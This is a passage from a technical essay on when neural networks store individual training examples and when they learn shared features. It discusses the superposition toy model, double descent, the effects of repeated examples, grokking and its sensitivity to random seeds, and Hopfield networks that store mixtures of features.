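The formula is also consistent with the effects of weight decay and training time. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, removes the peak because it limits the influence of small singular values, and weight decay works in a similar way. In gradient descent, each step multiplies the error along direction r by 1 − ησᵣ², where η is the learning rate. Directions with small singular values therefore take longest to fit, so a short training run barely fits them.

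### How far the linear account applies to the toy model

The analysis of linear regression does not directly give the location of the toy model's peak. A common rule puts the peak where the number of parameters equals the number of examples times the number of outputs. *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* (Lupidi, Gideoni and Jayalath, 2023) applies this rule to autoencoders. The two-unit model has 30,000 parameters and 10,000 outputs, so the rule predicts a peak at T = 3, which is too low by a factor of several hundred.

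The encoder alone gives a better estimate. Suppose a model has chosen a place on the circle for each training example. To find a W that sends the examples there, it has to solve a linear regression for each hidden unit, with T equations and n = 10,000 unknowns. The places are arbitrary, so no rule predicts them for new inputs, and all of the regression's targets count as residuals. If the inputs were Gaussian and the model used the smallest possible weights, the average squared length of a new input's hidden vector would be approximately

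r²T/(n − T)

At T = 700, a new input would typically land 27% as far out as a stored example, where the biases suppress the output. At T = 5,000 it would land about as far out as a stored example, and at T = 9,900 about ten times as far. A model still storing examples at T = 9,900 would produce very large outputs for new inputs.

This calculation is only suggestive, because the toy model's inputs are sparse rather than Gaussian and W has to decode the hidden vectors as well as produce them. But it predicts high test loss when there are thousands of training examples, as in the experiments, and it shows how the loss can rise far above 1. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a different condition for the transition. In its experiments on language models, double descent began when the information in the training set exceeded the amount the model could store. In the toy model,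 that amount would depend on weight decay and training time as well as the number of parameters.

A linear autoencoder is the toy model without its ReLU and biases. Lupidi and colleagues trained one with 25 inputs on between 8 and 1.1 million examples and found no discernible peak. Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, proved that the test loss of the best linear autoencoder never rises as its narrowest layer gets wider. Their theorem assumes enough examples to cover every input dimension, so it does not apply to very small training sets.

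The best linear autoencoder projects its input onto the directions in which the training examples vary most. It drops directions with small singular values, whereas regression divides by those values. The projection's error is the part of the input that it leaves out, which cannot be longer than the input. With inputs of length 1, the test loss therefore cannot exceed 1, whatever the training set. The toy model's loss does exceed 1, which must be due to its ReLU and biases.

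The peak returns when a linear model has to do something other than copy its input. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) demonstrates this in linear denoisers, which learn to turn noisy inputs into clean ones. Adding a nonlinear layer does not necessarily move the peak. In *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020), a network with a fixed random nonlinear layer had its peak where the number of trainable parameters equalled the number of examples, as in linear regression. Only the last layer learned, so training was still a linear regression. In the toy model, by contrast, the hidden representation changes during training, and the model can switch from representing examples to representing features.

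Noise in the training data may explain why experiments on other nonlinear autoencoders gave different results. Lupidi and colleagues varied the widths of one autoencoder and found no double descent. Rahimi and colleagues used similar data, in which a few hidden variables generate all the inputs, but added much stronger noise to some of the training examples and tested on clean ones. They found double descent and sometimes a third descent. In one case with noise in 70% of the examples, some models did worse when trained on 10,000 examples than on 5,000. Double descent disappeared when 20% of the examples or fewer had noise.

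These results are compatible if the peak requires large residuals. An autoencoder with enough hidden units to represent the few variables behind its data leaves little unexplained unless the noise is strong. The toy model has two hidden units for 10,000 independent features, so it leaves almost everything unexplained even without noise. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has derived the toy model's peak from it. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), more general theories have not yet explained double descent in full generality either. These include universal coding, which studies how well data from an unknown source can be predicted, and singular learning theory, which covers models such as deep networks.

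Schaeffer and colleagues also question the contrast between example features and shared features, and ICLR Blogposts call it incorrect. Henighan and colleagues equate overfitting with storing examples in superposition. In linear regression, though, a model with more parameters than examples builds its solution entirely from the training examples, and it can still predict well if new inputs have enough in common with them. The table of inner products between examples, which determines this solution, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the corresponding table for features.

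Directions built from training examples can generalise, but in the toy model with a small training set, new inputs have too little in common with the stored examples for this to happen.

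## Experiments that change how often features and examples appear

Adding examples to a training set also makes every feature appear more often, so experiments that change only T cannot show whether the number of examples or the frequency of features leads a model to learn shared features. Adam Jermyn followed his replication with two extensions, published alongside the work of Henighan and colleagues. He varied how often features appear in the first and how often particular examples appear in the second.

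### How many appearances a feature needs

Henighan and colleagues had suggested to Jermyn two explanations for the training set size at which models start learning shared features instead of memorising examples. A model might learn shared features once it can no longer store the examples, for instance because weight decay keeps its weights too small. In that case, stronger weight decay should make the change happen at smaller training sets. Alternatively, a model might learn them once each feature has appeared several times in different combinations, which makes it possible to tell features apart. The change should then happen at a fixed value of T(1 − S), the expected number of appearances per feature.

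Jermyn trained models with different rates of weight decay and recorded the highest feature dimensionality in each. This value jumps when a model begins to learn features, and it jumped at the same training-set size for every rate. He then varied the sparsity S and plotted the highest dimensionality against T(1 − S), the expected number of times each feature appears in T training examples. The curves for very different sparsities lined up, with the jump at roughly ten appearances per feature.

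The weight-decay result counts against the first explanation, though perhaps less than it seems to. By the rough estimate given earlier, the learning-rate schedule stops the weights from growing before a weight decay of 0.01 does, so reducing weight decay below 0.01 would hardly affect how many examples fit. A weight decay of 0.1 would affect it, because it shrinks an otherwise unchanging weight by about 92% over the whole schedule. The test is therefore informative only for weight decay well above 0.01.

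Ten is also a rough figure, since the pentagon of features first formed at five appearances per feature in the original experiment and at 20 in Jermyn's replication. The curves lined up less well in models with more hidden units. After the jump, the highest dimensionality fell again as the training set grew, which neither explanation predicts. Jermyn thought something else might also be happening.

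With n = 10,000 and S = 0.999, two examples that share one feature share a second only about 1% of the time, so two appearances are usually enough to tell a feature apart from the others. The need for ten appearances must therefore have another explanation. It may be that the model learns a feature only when doing so lowers the training loss by more than storing an example would. Jermyn's second extension is relevant to this possibility.

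### Repeated examples

Jermyn duplicated some examples in training sets that were large enough for the model to learn features. An example that appeared two or three times made no difference. But when one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, it took one of the five places in the pentagon, and the model learned only four features. When several examples were repeated, each took one place. When more than five were repeated, the model stored five of them and learned no features.

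A model can therefore hold stored examples and shared features at the same time. They compete because a narrow model cannot represent most features, a state Guo and colleagues call partial representation. In a model wide enough to represent every feature, a stored example would presumably add some interference instead of displacing a feature.

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes a similar displacement in language models. Models that overfitted repeated text became disproportionately worse at copying sequences, an ability that applies to any text. Their induction heads, the components thought to do the copying, also deteriorated. In a two-layer model, a component that responds to specific combinations of words seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. The study did not measure how many parameters were used for memorisation, so it remains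 an interpretation that memorisation and copying competed for space.

Jermyn estimates how many copies an example needs before storing it lowers the summed loss more than learning a feature does. A feature of typical strength A appears T(1 − S) times, so learning it perfectly lowers the loss by about A · T(1 − S). An example has about n(1 − S) active features, so storing one that occurs R times lowers the loss by about R · A · n(1 − S). Storing the example therefore lowers the loss more when R > T/n, whatever the sparsity.

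This argument counts loss in proportion to strength and ignores constant factors. The model's actual loss is squared error, and since every input has length 1, the exact version is even simpler. A model that outputs only zeros has a total error of T over the training set, and each of the n features accounts for an average share of T/n. Storing an example that occurs R times removes R. The condition is again

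R > T/n

but now without a missing constant. With T = 30,000 and n = 10,000, learning an average feature removes 3 and storing the example with five copies removes 5, which agrees with what Jermyn saw. Imperfect reconstruction changes little, because a well-tuned pentagon recovers about 95% of the squared strength of features that appear one at a time.

Jermyn tested the rule on two-unit models with one repeated example, using two settings: n = 10,000 with S = 0.999, and n = 1,000 with S = 0.99. He counted the example as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1% of all examples. At large T/n, the line R = 0.4T/n separated the memorised examples from the others. At low T/n the rule failed, and models needed more than T/n copies to memorise the example. The results were noisy, and near the boundary some models memorised the example for a while and then lost it.

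The number of copies needed grows in proportion to T/n in large training sets, but it is less than half of what the loss comparison predicts. Jermyn's measure may partly explain the gap, since an example can stand out from 99.9% of the others before the model reproduces it well. The model may also start learning repeated examples earlier in training. The squared projections of the training inputs add up to about R + T/n along the direction of a repeated example, where the T/n comes from other examples that share some of its features, but to only T/n along the direction of an average feature. A linear autoencoder that starts from small weights first learns the directions with the largest totals, and if the toy model does something similar, even a few copies would help.

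Chance differences between features might explain the failure at low T/n. The repeated example has to displace one of the five features that the model would otherwise learn, and those features may be unusually strong. If they are the strongest five of 10,000, each has at least about 2.7 times the average total squared strength at T = n, but only about 1.14 times at T = 100n. The model would then need extra copies of the example mainly in small training sets. This explanation assumes that narrow models learn the features that happen to be strongest in the training set, which these experiments did not test.

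### Does the number of appearances matter, or the number of features?

The comparison of gains also applies to ordinary training sets, where R = 1. Storing any one example removes 1 from the total error and learning a feature removes T/n, so the model should learn features once T reaches about n. The ten-appearances rule puts the change at T = 10/(1 − S). In the original setting, both rules give T = 10,000. They agree whenever n(1 − S) = 10, which means that an example has ten active features on average. The "ten" in the ten-appearances rule might therefore just be the average number of active features in an example.

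Other settings would separate the two rules:

| n | S | Active features per example | Change predicted by ten appearances | Change predicted by T = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 10 | T = 10,000 | T = 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |

Jermyn used the settings in the first two rows for repeated examples, and Hobbhahn's replication used those in the second. In the third row, about 63% of example pairs share a feature, which would make the examples harder to store and complicate the comparison. The fourth row avoids most of this problem because only about 10% of pairs overlap.

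Jermyn's first extension may already distinguish between the two rules, but he does not say whether he kept n at 10,000 while he varied S. If he did, the aligned curves are evidence against T = n, which predicts the same training-set size at every sparsity. If he also changed n so that examples kept ten active features, both rules predict the alignment.

The experiment with repeated examples has the same ambiguity. Both settings have n(1 − S) = 10, so the line R = 0.4T/n is also where R equals 4% of a feature's expected number of appearances. The loss argument implies that the threshold does not depend on sparsity, but the published runs do not test this.

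The case R = 1 raises a further difficulty, because the comparison assumes that one stored example takes the place of one feature, as the repeated examples did. By the earlier estimate, however, two hidden units can store about 30 examples exactly within the usual training schedule, which would remove about 30 from the total error. Five average features remove 5T/n, which reaches 30 only at T = 6n, or 60,000. Even the five strongest features would not match this until about T = 30,000. At T = 20,000, a model could therefore get a lower training loss by storing 30 arbitrary examples and ignoring the rest, yet Jermyn's models had learned features by that size. Similarly, models with more than five repeated examples stored only five of them, although a larger polygon would have held more. Training does not always find the solution with the lowest loss, so comparing losses is not enough to predict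 what a model learns.

### Counts and ratios in language models

Some measurements on language models fit one rule better than the other, although neither rule was derived for such models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map from a model's internal representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. To test a map, they used it to edit the representation of one subject and checked whether the model then gave another subject's answer.

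These edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once subjects and answers had appeared together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held for versions of the models saved at different points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The requirement therefore looks like a count rather than a fixed share of the training data, which would have risen almost fiftyfold over that range. However, the evidence is correlational, comes from three models, and concerns a map shared by many facts rather than a single feature like those in the toy model.

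One relation shows that a model can recall facts without such a map. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits worked only 44% of the time. The model may have stored these facts one by one, though Merullo and colleagues do not establish how it recalls them.

By contrast, how well a model memorises a repeated passage depends on the size of the whole training set. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into both sets, with each text appearing between 0 and 256 times. On nearly all tasks, the models trained on the larger set needed more copies of a text to memorise it equally well. The researchers assigned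 the number of copies at random, so the comparison is not distorted by some texts being easier to memorise.

The rule R > T/n predicts this if n stays the same, but the cause may be different. In a larger training set, copies of a text are further apart, and a language model can forget the text between copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, it memorised more than usual. The toy model has no such gaps, since every update uses the whole training set. The 8-billion-parameter models also memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models, and Jermyn's rule does not include model size.

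### Features that appear only once

More than a third of the features appear exactly once at T = 1,000 in the original setting. If several of these features appear in the same example, a model cannot tell them apart. Storing such an example does not help the toy model with new inputs, but it can help in other learning problems.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the main theoretical argument that low test error can require memorisation. Suppose the task is to classify images, and each class consists of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A learner may be unable to label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one member. If it has seen exactly one, the subpopulation might be so rare that memorising the label is pointless, or it might make up about 1/T of all images, in which case memorising the label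 noticeably reduces test error. A single example is not enough to distinguish these two cases. If there are enough subpopulations of the second kind, the learner therefore has to memorise labels for both kinds to get close to the lowest possible test error.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the learner labels wrongly)

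Here τ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. This gives τ ≈ 0.47/T, about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. Roughly 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that failed to fit them would have a test error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error, which is around 15% for ten equally common classes.

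By the same argument, a learner should remember the label on an example it has seen only once if that label is more likely to be right than any alternative, even though some of these labels will be wrong. Remembering a label can do harm when many similar examples contradict it.

Feldman calls a label memorised if the learner gets that example right when it is in the training set but probably wouldn't if it were left out. The definition doesn't cover how a network represents the example, so a memorised label need not involve an example feature. As evidence that preventing memorisation reduces accuracy, Feldman cites models trained with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of any single example. These models classified 98% of handwritten digits and 82.7% of photographed house numbers correctly, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without it. But private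 training also disturbs what a model learns from common examples, so rare examples may not explain the whole difference.

Later work has extended the argument. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) describes a result by Brown and colleagues that, for certain problems of this kind, an accurate learner must retain a constant fraction of all the information in its training set. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

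Feldman's argument requires that a correct prediction on one example carry over to others from the same subpopulation. This doesn't happen in the toy model, because new inputs have too little in common with the stored examples. All features also have the same frequency, so there is no long tail of rare features and none of the uncertainty that the argument relies on.

### Recombining rare features

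A model could get round this condition if it worked out a rare feature's contribution to the label from the one example that contains it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves that this is possible in linear regression. Each feature in its model contributes a fixed amount to the label, and most examples contain at most one rare feature. Suppose the model has learned from many examples that feature A adds 2 and feature B adds 3. If the only example with rare feature C also contains A and B and has the label 9, then C must add 4. Once the model has also worked out what another rare feature, D, adds, it can predict the label of an input that contains both C and D, even though no training example contains both.

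If C and D appear only together, the data determine their sum but not how it splits between them. Gradient descent from zero then gives each an equal share, which is usually wrong. What a model can learn from a single appearance of a feature therefore depends on the other features in that example, and two random training sets of the same size can differ in this way too. In the toy model at T = 1,000, the features that appear alongside a once-seen feature are mostly just as rare, so the subtraction would seldom work even if the model could perform it.

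The theorem requires feature frequencies to fall steeply from common to rare. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, Zhou and colleagues found larger errors when frequencies fell more slowly, because rare features appeared together more often. When labels are noisy, the error for a feature seen only once includes all the noise in its one label, and further appearances reduce the error.

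Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks on an addition task. Each input consisted of three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to output the sum of their values. Ten unfamiliar characters, with assigned values from 0 to 9, appeared in one training example each. Each test input contained two of these characters. Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. With strong weight decay, which kept them from fitting the training data as closely, their losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth network, which mixed the three images from its first layer onwards, had a loss of about 23 in both cases.

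So memorising the rare characters was not enough, and the network also had to be able to separate the parts of an input. It is less certain that memorising them was necessary, because strong weight decay may also have weakened the networks in other ways. Removing the ten characters from the training set and changing nothing else would isolate their contribution. Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to coincide with an unrelated one.

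## Experiments that compare different training sets of the same size

Henighan and colleagues did not quantify their remark that some random training sets favour memorisation and others generalisation. They drew four sets at each size and published only the mean test loss. Their peak mean of 1.01 could come from four losses of 1.01, or from three of 1.00 and one of 1.04. The sample is also so small that if one training set in five behaved differently from the rest, four draws would miss that kind 41% of the time.

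Orthogonality, the example given of what favours memorisation, cannot explain any differences between random draws of the training set near the transition, because random sets of that size are practically never orthogonal.

Marius Hobbhahn replicated the experiment with 1,000 features and reported that the change from memorisation to generalisation happened at the same training-set size across seeds, but did not say whether the seeds changed the training set, the starting weights or both. Adam Jermyn's repeated runs also agreed with one another, so chance in a single run is unlikely to explain why his models needed four times as many examples as the original models to form the pentagon of features.

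### How a stable threshold allows different outcomes

Hobbhahn's report and the 2023 remark can both be true, because the threshold may be stable for the typical training set even if individual sets near the threshold give different results.

In the toy model, large random training sets have similar overall statistics. One example is the number of shared features, summed over all pairs of examples. At T = 10 the expected total is 0.45, so one set may have no overlaps and another may have two. At T = 700 the expected total is about 2,450, with a standard deviation of 3%, and at T = 5,000 the standard deviation is below 1%. The most frequent features differ from set to set, but their counts vary little. At T = 10,000, the most frequent feature appears between 23 and 26 times in about nine sets out of ten. If the transition depends on such totals, it should occur at nearly the same training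 set size for every data seed.

An addition task shows how two training sets of the same size can have opposite results. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. Their network gives each number k an adjustable vector Eₖ, adds the vectors of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. If the network fits both, and its decoder never gives the same answer for two different vectors, then E₀ + E₂ must equal 2E₁. Enough such equations force the vectors to be equally spaced along a line. The network can then answer any new pair whose total occurred in training.

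The numbers 0 to 3 form ten pairs, ignoring order. The training set 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 gives two equations, E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ and E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂, which are enough to fix the line. The training set 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3, 3 + 3 also has four pairs, but all its totals are different, so it gives no equations. Checking every possible training set gives these proportions:

| Training pairs, out of 10 | Training sets that fix the line |
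|---|---|
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 8 | 73% |
| 9 | 100% |

With seven pairs, success and failure are about equally likely, but the training set size at which success becomes likely is fixed by the task. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of success jumps when the training set contains about 40% of all pairs. The time trained networks took to form the line changed sharply at about the same point.

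Only three of the 210 possible four-pair training sets fix the line. According to the equations that Liu and colleagues use for the movement of the vectors, the one described above takes about 38% longer to form the line than the other two.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found similar behaviour in a small transformer (11,856 parameters), the type of network behind current language models. The network had to give the last digit of ab + cd for four digits a, b, c and d. Each training set was a random selection from the 10,000 possible inputs. The seed determined which inputs were selected and their order during training, while the starting weights were always the same. Ootani counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on inputs outside the training set.

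None of five runs succeeded with 1,000 training examples, four of ten succeeded with 2,000, and all ten succeeded with 3,000. On a related task, finding the last digit of (a + b)(c + d), the success rate was three in ten with 2,000 examples and nine in ten with 3,000. The seed therefore mattered most near the threshold. If Henighan and colleagues had tested a size at which 40% of draws generalise, their four draws would all have given the same result about 15% of the time.

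### Separating the training set from the optimiser

Ootani's seed changed both the selection of examples and their order, so the choice of training set may not have caused all the failures. Even rounding errors could change the result. On a simpler task, predicting the last digit of a + b, Ootani ran each of 300 seeds twice, once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding.

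Using four threads instead of one changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. Of these, 21 went from success to failure and 28 from failure to success, so the overall success rate barely changed. Still, 72% of the 74 seeds that succeeded with one thread also succeeded with four, compared with 12% of the other 226. The selection and order of the examples therefore affected the chance of success but did not fully determine the outcome.

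Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, mathematically separate the influence of the training set from that of the optimiser. For a given training set, they consider every solution that fits the examples by a required margin with the smallest possible weights, and treat these solutions as an idealised end point of long training with weight decay. They call a training set "all-good" if all of the solutions generalise, "no-good" if none does, and "mixed" if only some do. Under this idealisation, the optimiser affects whether the model generalises only if the training set is mixed.

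Gu and colleagues use square tables in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, and the training set is a random selection of a fixed number of cells. One such table is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They proved that for modular addition, the probability of drawing an all-good training set approaches 1 as the table grows, as long as the training set contains a fixed fraction of the cells. For most tables of this kind, however, the training cells contain too little information about the missing ones for any method to predict them well. It is still unknown whether some tasks keep producing mixed training sets as they grow.

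Gu and colleagues also trained networks on ten versions of a 97 × 97 addition table with shuffled rows, columns and symbols. All 30 runs memorised the training cells and later generalised, but the delay varied. They attribute about 93% of the variance in the timing to the optimisation seed. Shuffling the table while keeping the same training cells is equivalent to choosing different cells from the ordinary addition table. So if the training cells stayed the same when the optimisation seed changed, differences between training sets explain at most about 7% of the variance.

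Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, seems to report the opposite, that initialisation explains only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to generalisation. But the paper compares 384 training configurations that differ in amount of data, network width, learning rate and weight decay. Doubling the share of examples used for training made networks generalise about four times sooner. Repeating ten configurations with five seeds each changed the time by a median of about 8%, and by up to 18% near the boundary between configurations that generalised and those that did not. Seed effects of this size are small compared with the effects of such large changes in configuration, but they can still account for most of the variation when everything else stays nearly the same.

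The effect of the seed also depends on the training method. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) found that networks learning modular addition were highly sensitive to the seed, but that small changes to training could remove this sensitivity.

### Optimisation failures in the toy model

Some of Jermyn's models learned shared features and then lost them, although their training sets did not change. The examples drawn for a training set therefore did not alone determine which kind of feature a model represented. These models would have counted as generalising if training had stopped before they lost the shared features.

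Optimisation can fail on small training sets too. The model sometimes arranged the examples on two circles where one would have worked. Examples on the outer circle have longer hidden vectors, which tends to raise their example dimensionality. A reader who looks only at these dimensionality scores could mistake the failure for a difference between the examples.

In some experiments, Henighan and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest training loss. This removes many failed runs, but it might also favour memorisation. By the earlier estimate, a model at T = 20,000 can reach a lower training loss by storing 30 examples than by learning five shared features. If one of ten initialisations led to stored examples and the other nine led to shared features, this selection would keep the memorising model. The transition would then appear to happen at a larger training set size than it does in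 a typical run.

Even when all models memorise, their starting weights can affect how they respond to new inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same random labels made the same predictions on the training images but substantially different predictions on new ones. Similarly, the toy model can arrange five orthogonal examples around the circle in 12 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, all with the same training loss. The position of a new input that shares features with two of the examples depends on whether those two are neighbours.

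One could measure how much the choice of training examples matters in the toy model by training it on 20 different training sets of the same size, using the same 20 sets of starting weights for each, and keeping all the results. This would be repeated at several training set sizes near the transition. If the choice matters, models with the same training set should give matching results more often than models with the same starting weights. Four hidden units would be better than two for this test, because wider models train more consistently.

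### Deliberate changes to the content

Researchers can make training sets of the same size differ much more than random draws from one distribution would. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, trained networks on 30% of all number pairs in modular arithmetic. They chose the pairs at random, spread them evenly over the numbers, or favoured some numbers over others.

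The networks generalised faster with the even selection than with the random one when each update used a small batch of examples. The advantage largely disappeared with batches of 512 or more. With the uneven selection, the networks fitted the training data but generalised poorly.

A random selection of this size is already fairly even. With 97 numbers, each appears as the first number in about 29 training pairs, with a standard deviation of about 15% of that mean. In the toy model, the number of training examples containing each feature varies more, with a standard deviation of about 32% of the mean at T = 10,000. However, AlquBoj and colleagues trace much of the problem to numbers that are missing from many batches, so training rarely updates their vectors. This cannot happen in the toy model, where every update uses the whole training set.

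In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions and changed the variety of sentences in the training data. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data, so a model had to be tested on new kinds of sentence to find out which rule it had learned.

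Each training set contained 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements that the model had to copy. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different grammatical structures among the statements and trained 50 models on each set. The models trained on the same set differed in their starting weights and in the order of the data.

| Different structures in the copied statements | Behaviour on new kinds of sentence |
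|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable during training, but the models apply the correct rule only to familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swings during training and differs between seeds |
| 50 or more | Models reliably learn the correct rule |

The starting weights and data order therefore had little effect on the final behaviour when the training data were very uniform or very varied, and a large effect in between. This experiment cannot show how much chance differences between training sets matter, because the researchers did not compare several random sets with the same number of structures.

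In another experiment, Qin and colleagues mixed copied statements that favour the correct rule with others that favour the simpler one. In every run that became stable, the final accuracy on new kinds of sentence was close to either 0% or 100%. Some mixtures produced both results, depending on the seed, so their average accuracy describes none of the stable models. The mean test loss in the toy model could also fail to describe any individual model if some draws lead to memorisation and others to generalisation.

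### Choosing examples to steer the result

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to choose training data that would lead a model to one of two solutions. They trained transformers to classify whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A model could therefore classify every training sequence correctly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. They tested the models on the omitted sequences, where a model that checks nesting scores 1 and a model that compares counts scores 0.

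To decide which sequences to add, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a model's weights have to be set to keep its loss low. Under a Bayesian theory of learning, if two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more likely. The researchers estimated how giving more weight to each training sequence would change the coefficients of the two solutions.

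These estimates pointed to two types of sequence. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of either kind, and their running count of opening minus closing brackets is below zero for much of the sequence. Both solutions reject both types, so neither type is direct evidence of which solution is correct.

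For each version of the data, the researchers trained 100 models, one for each combination of ten random seeds and ten shuffles. With the original data, the average test score was 0.31. With extra almost nested sequences, all 100 models learned to compare counts, and the average fell to 0.004. With extra almost equal sequences, more models learned to check nesting, and the average rose to 0.497.

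The second result came about because the coefficients of both solutions fell, and that of the nesting solution fell much further. Wang and Murfet had expected almost equal sequences to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. They suggest that their method, which predicts the effect of very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for changes of this size.

They also changed how much certain words counted in the training loss of a language model with 3 million parameters. These were mainly words that continued a sequence from earlier in the same text. Giving them no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them four times the normal weight made induction heads form sooner. Models trained with the higher weight often had three induction heads, whereas normally trained models typically had one or two.

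## Solvable theories of the change from storing examples to learning features

Theorists can calculate when the change from one solution to another should happen in two simplified models. One is a memory network without any training, which can be solved when it is very large. The other is the toy model with two hidden units and six features, studied with an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights.

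### A memory network whose patterns share features

A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, has N neurons, each in state +1 or −1. Every pair of neurons i and j has a coupling Jᵢⱼ. To update neuron i, the network multiplies the state of every other neuron by its coupling to i, adds up the results and takes the sign:

sᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)

A pattern of N signs is stable if updating the network leaves the pattern unchanged. The pattern works as a memory if the network also returns to it from slightly damaged copies.

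The couplings come directly from the P patterns that the network is supposed to store. If xₚᵢ is the state of neuron i in pattern p, the Hebb rule is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ xₚᵢxₚⱼ

Neurons that usually have the same state get a positive coupling, and neurons that usually have different states get a negative one. This rule has no loss to minimise and no starting weights.

When the network is in pattern 1, the sum at neuron i equals x₁ᵢ plus interference from the other patterns. For independent random patterns, this interference has a standard deviation of about √(P/N). At P = 0.138N the standard deviation is 0.37, and the interference flips only about 0.4% of the neurons in the first update. But each error weakens the signal for the other neurons. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in 1987 that in large networks the errors stay below 2% up to about P = 0.138N. Beyond this limit the errors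 spread, and the network loses all its patterns at once.

Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, replaced the independent patterns with mixtures of D hidden features. Each feature is itself a random pattern of N signs, fₖ, and each training pattern combines all of them:

xₚᵢ = sign(Σₖ cₚₖfₖᵢ)

The coefficients cₚₖ are random numbers from a normal distribution. The network receives only the P mixtures, not the features, so P corresponds to the number of training examples T in the toy model.

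Negri and colleagues calculated what is stable when N, P and D all grow towards infinity while the ratios P/N and D/N stay fixed. With few patterns, the training patterns are stable. With more, neither the patterns nor the features are stable, and the network settles into states that resemble neither, somewhat like the toy model's disordered middle range. With still more patterns, the features become stable, provided that D/N is below about 0.138. The change is abrupt: as P/N passes a critical value, the overlap between a feature and the state the network reaches from it jumps from zero to a high value. (The overlap is the average product of the two sets of signs, so it is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.)

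If D is much larger than N, the patterns are almost independent mixtures of features, and the network can also store the usual 0.138N of them. With fewer features, the patterns resemble one another more. Two patterns typically overlap by about 0.64/√D because they share features, compared with 1/√N for independent patterns. The network can therefore store fewer of them, and the limit on P/N falls to zero as D/N does.

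### How the features get into the couplings

The limit on D has the same value because a network with very many patterns becomes an ordinary Hopfield network that stores the features. Multiplying all couplings by N/P does not affect any sign, so we can treat Jᵢⱼ as the average of xₚᵢxₚⱼ over the training patterns. As P grows, this average approaches its expected value. That value depends only on how far neurons i and j agree across the features:

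Rᵢⱼ = (1/D) Σₖ fₖᵢfₖⱼ

For two normally distributed sums with correlation R, the expected product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin R. Between different neurons, R is typically only about 1/√D, and for such small values arcsin R is nearly equal to R. The couplings therefore approach

Jᵢⱼ ≈ (2/π) · (1/D) Σₖ fₖᵢfₖⱼ

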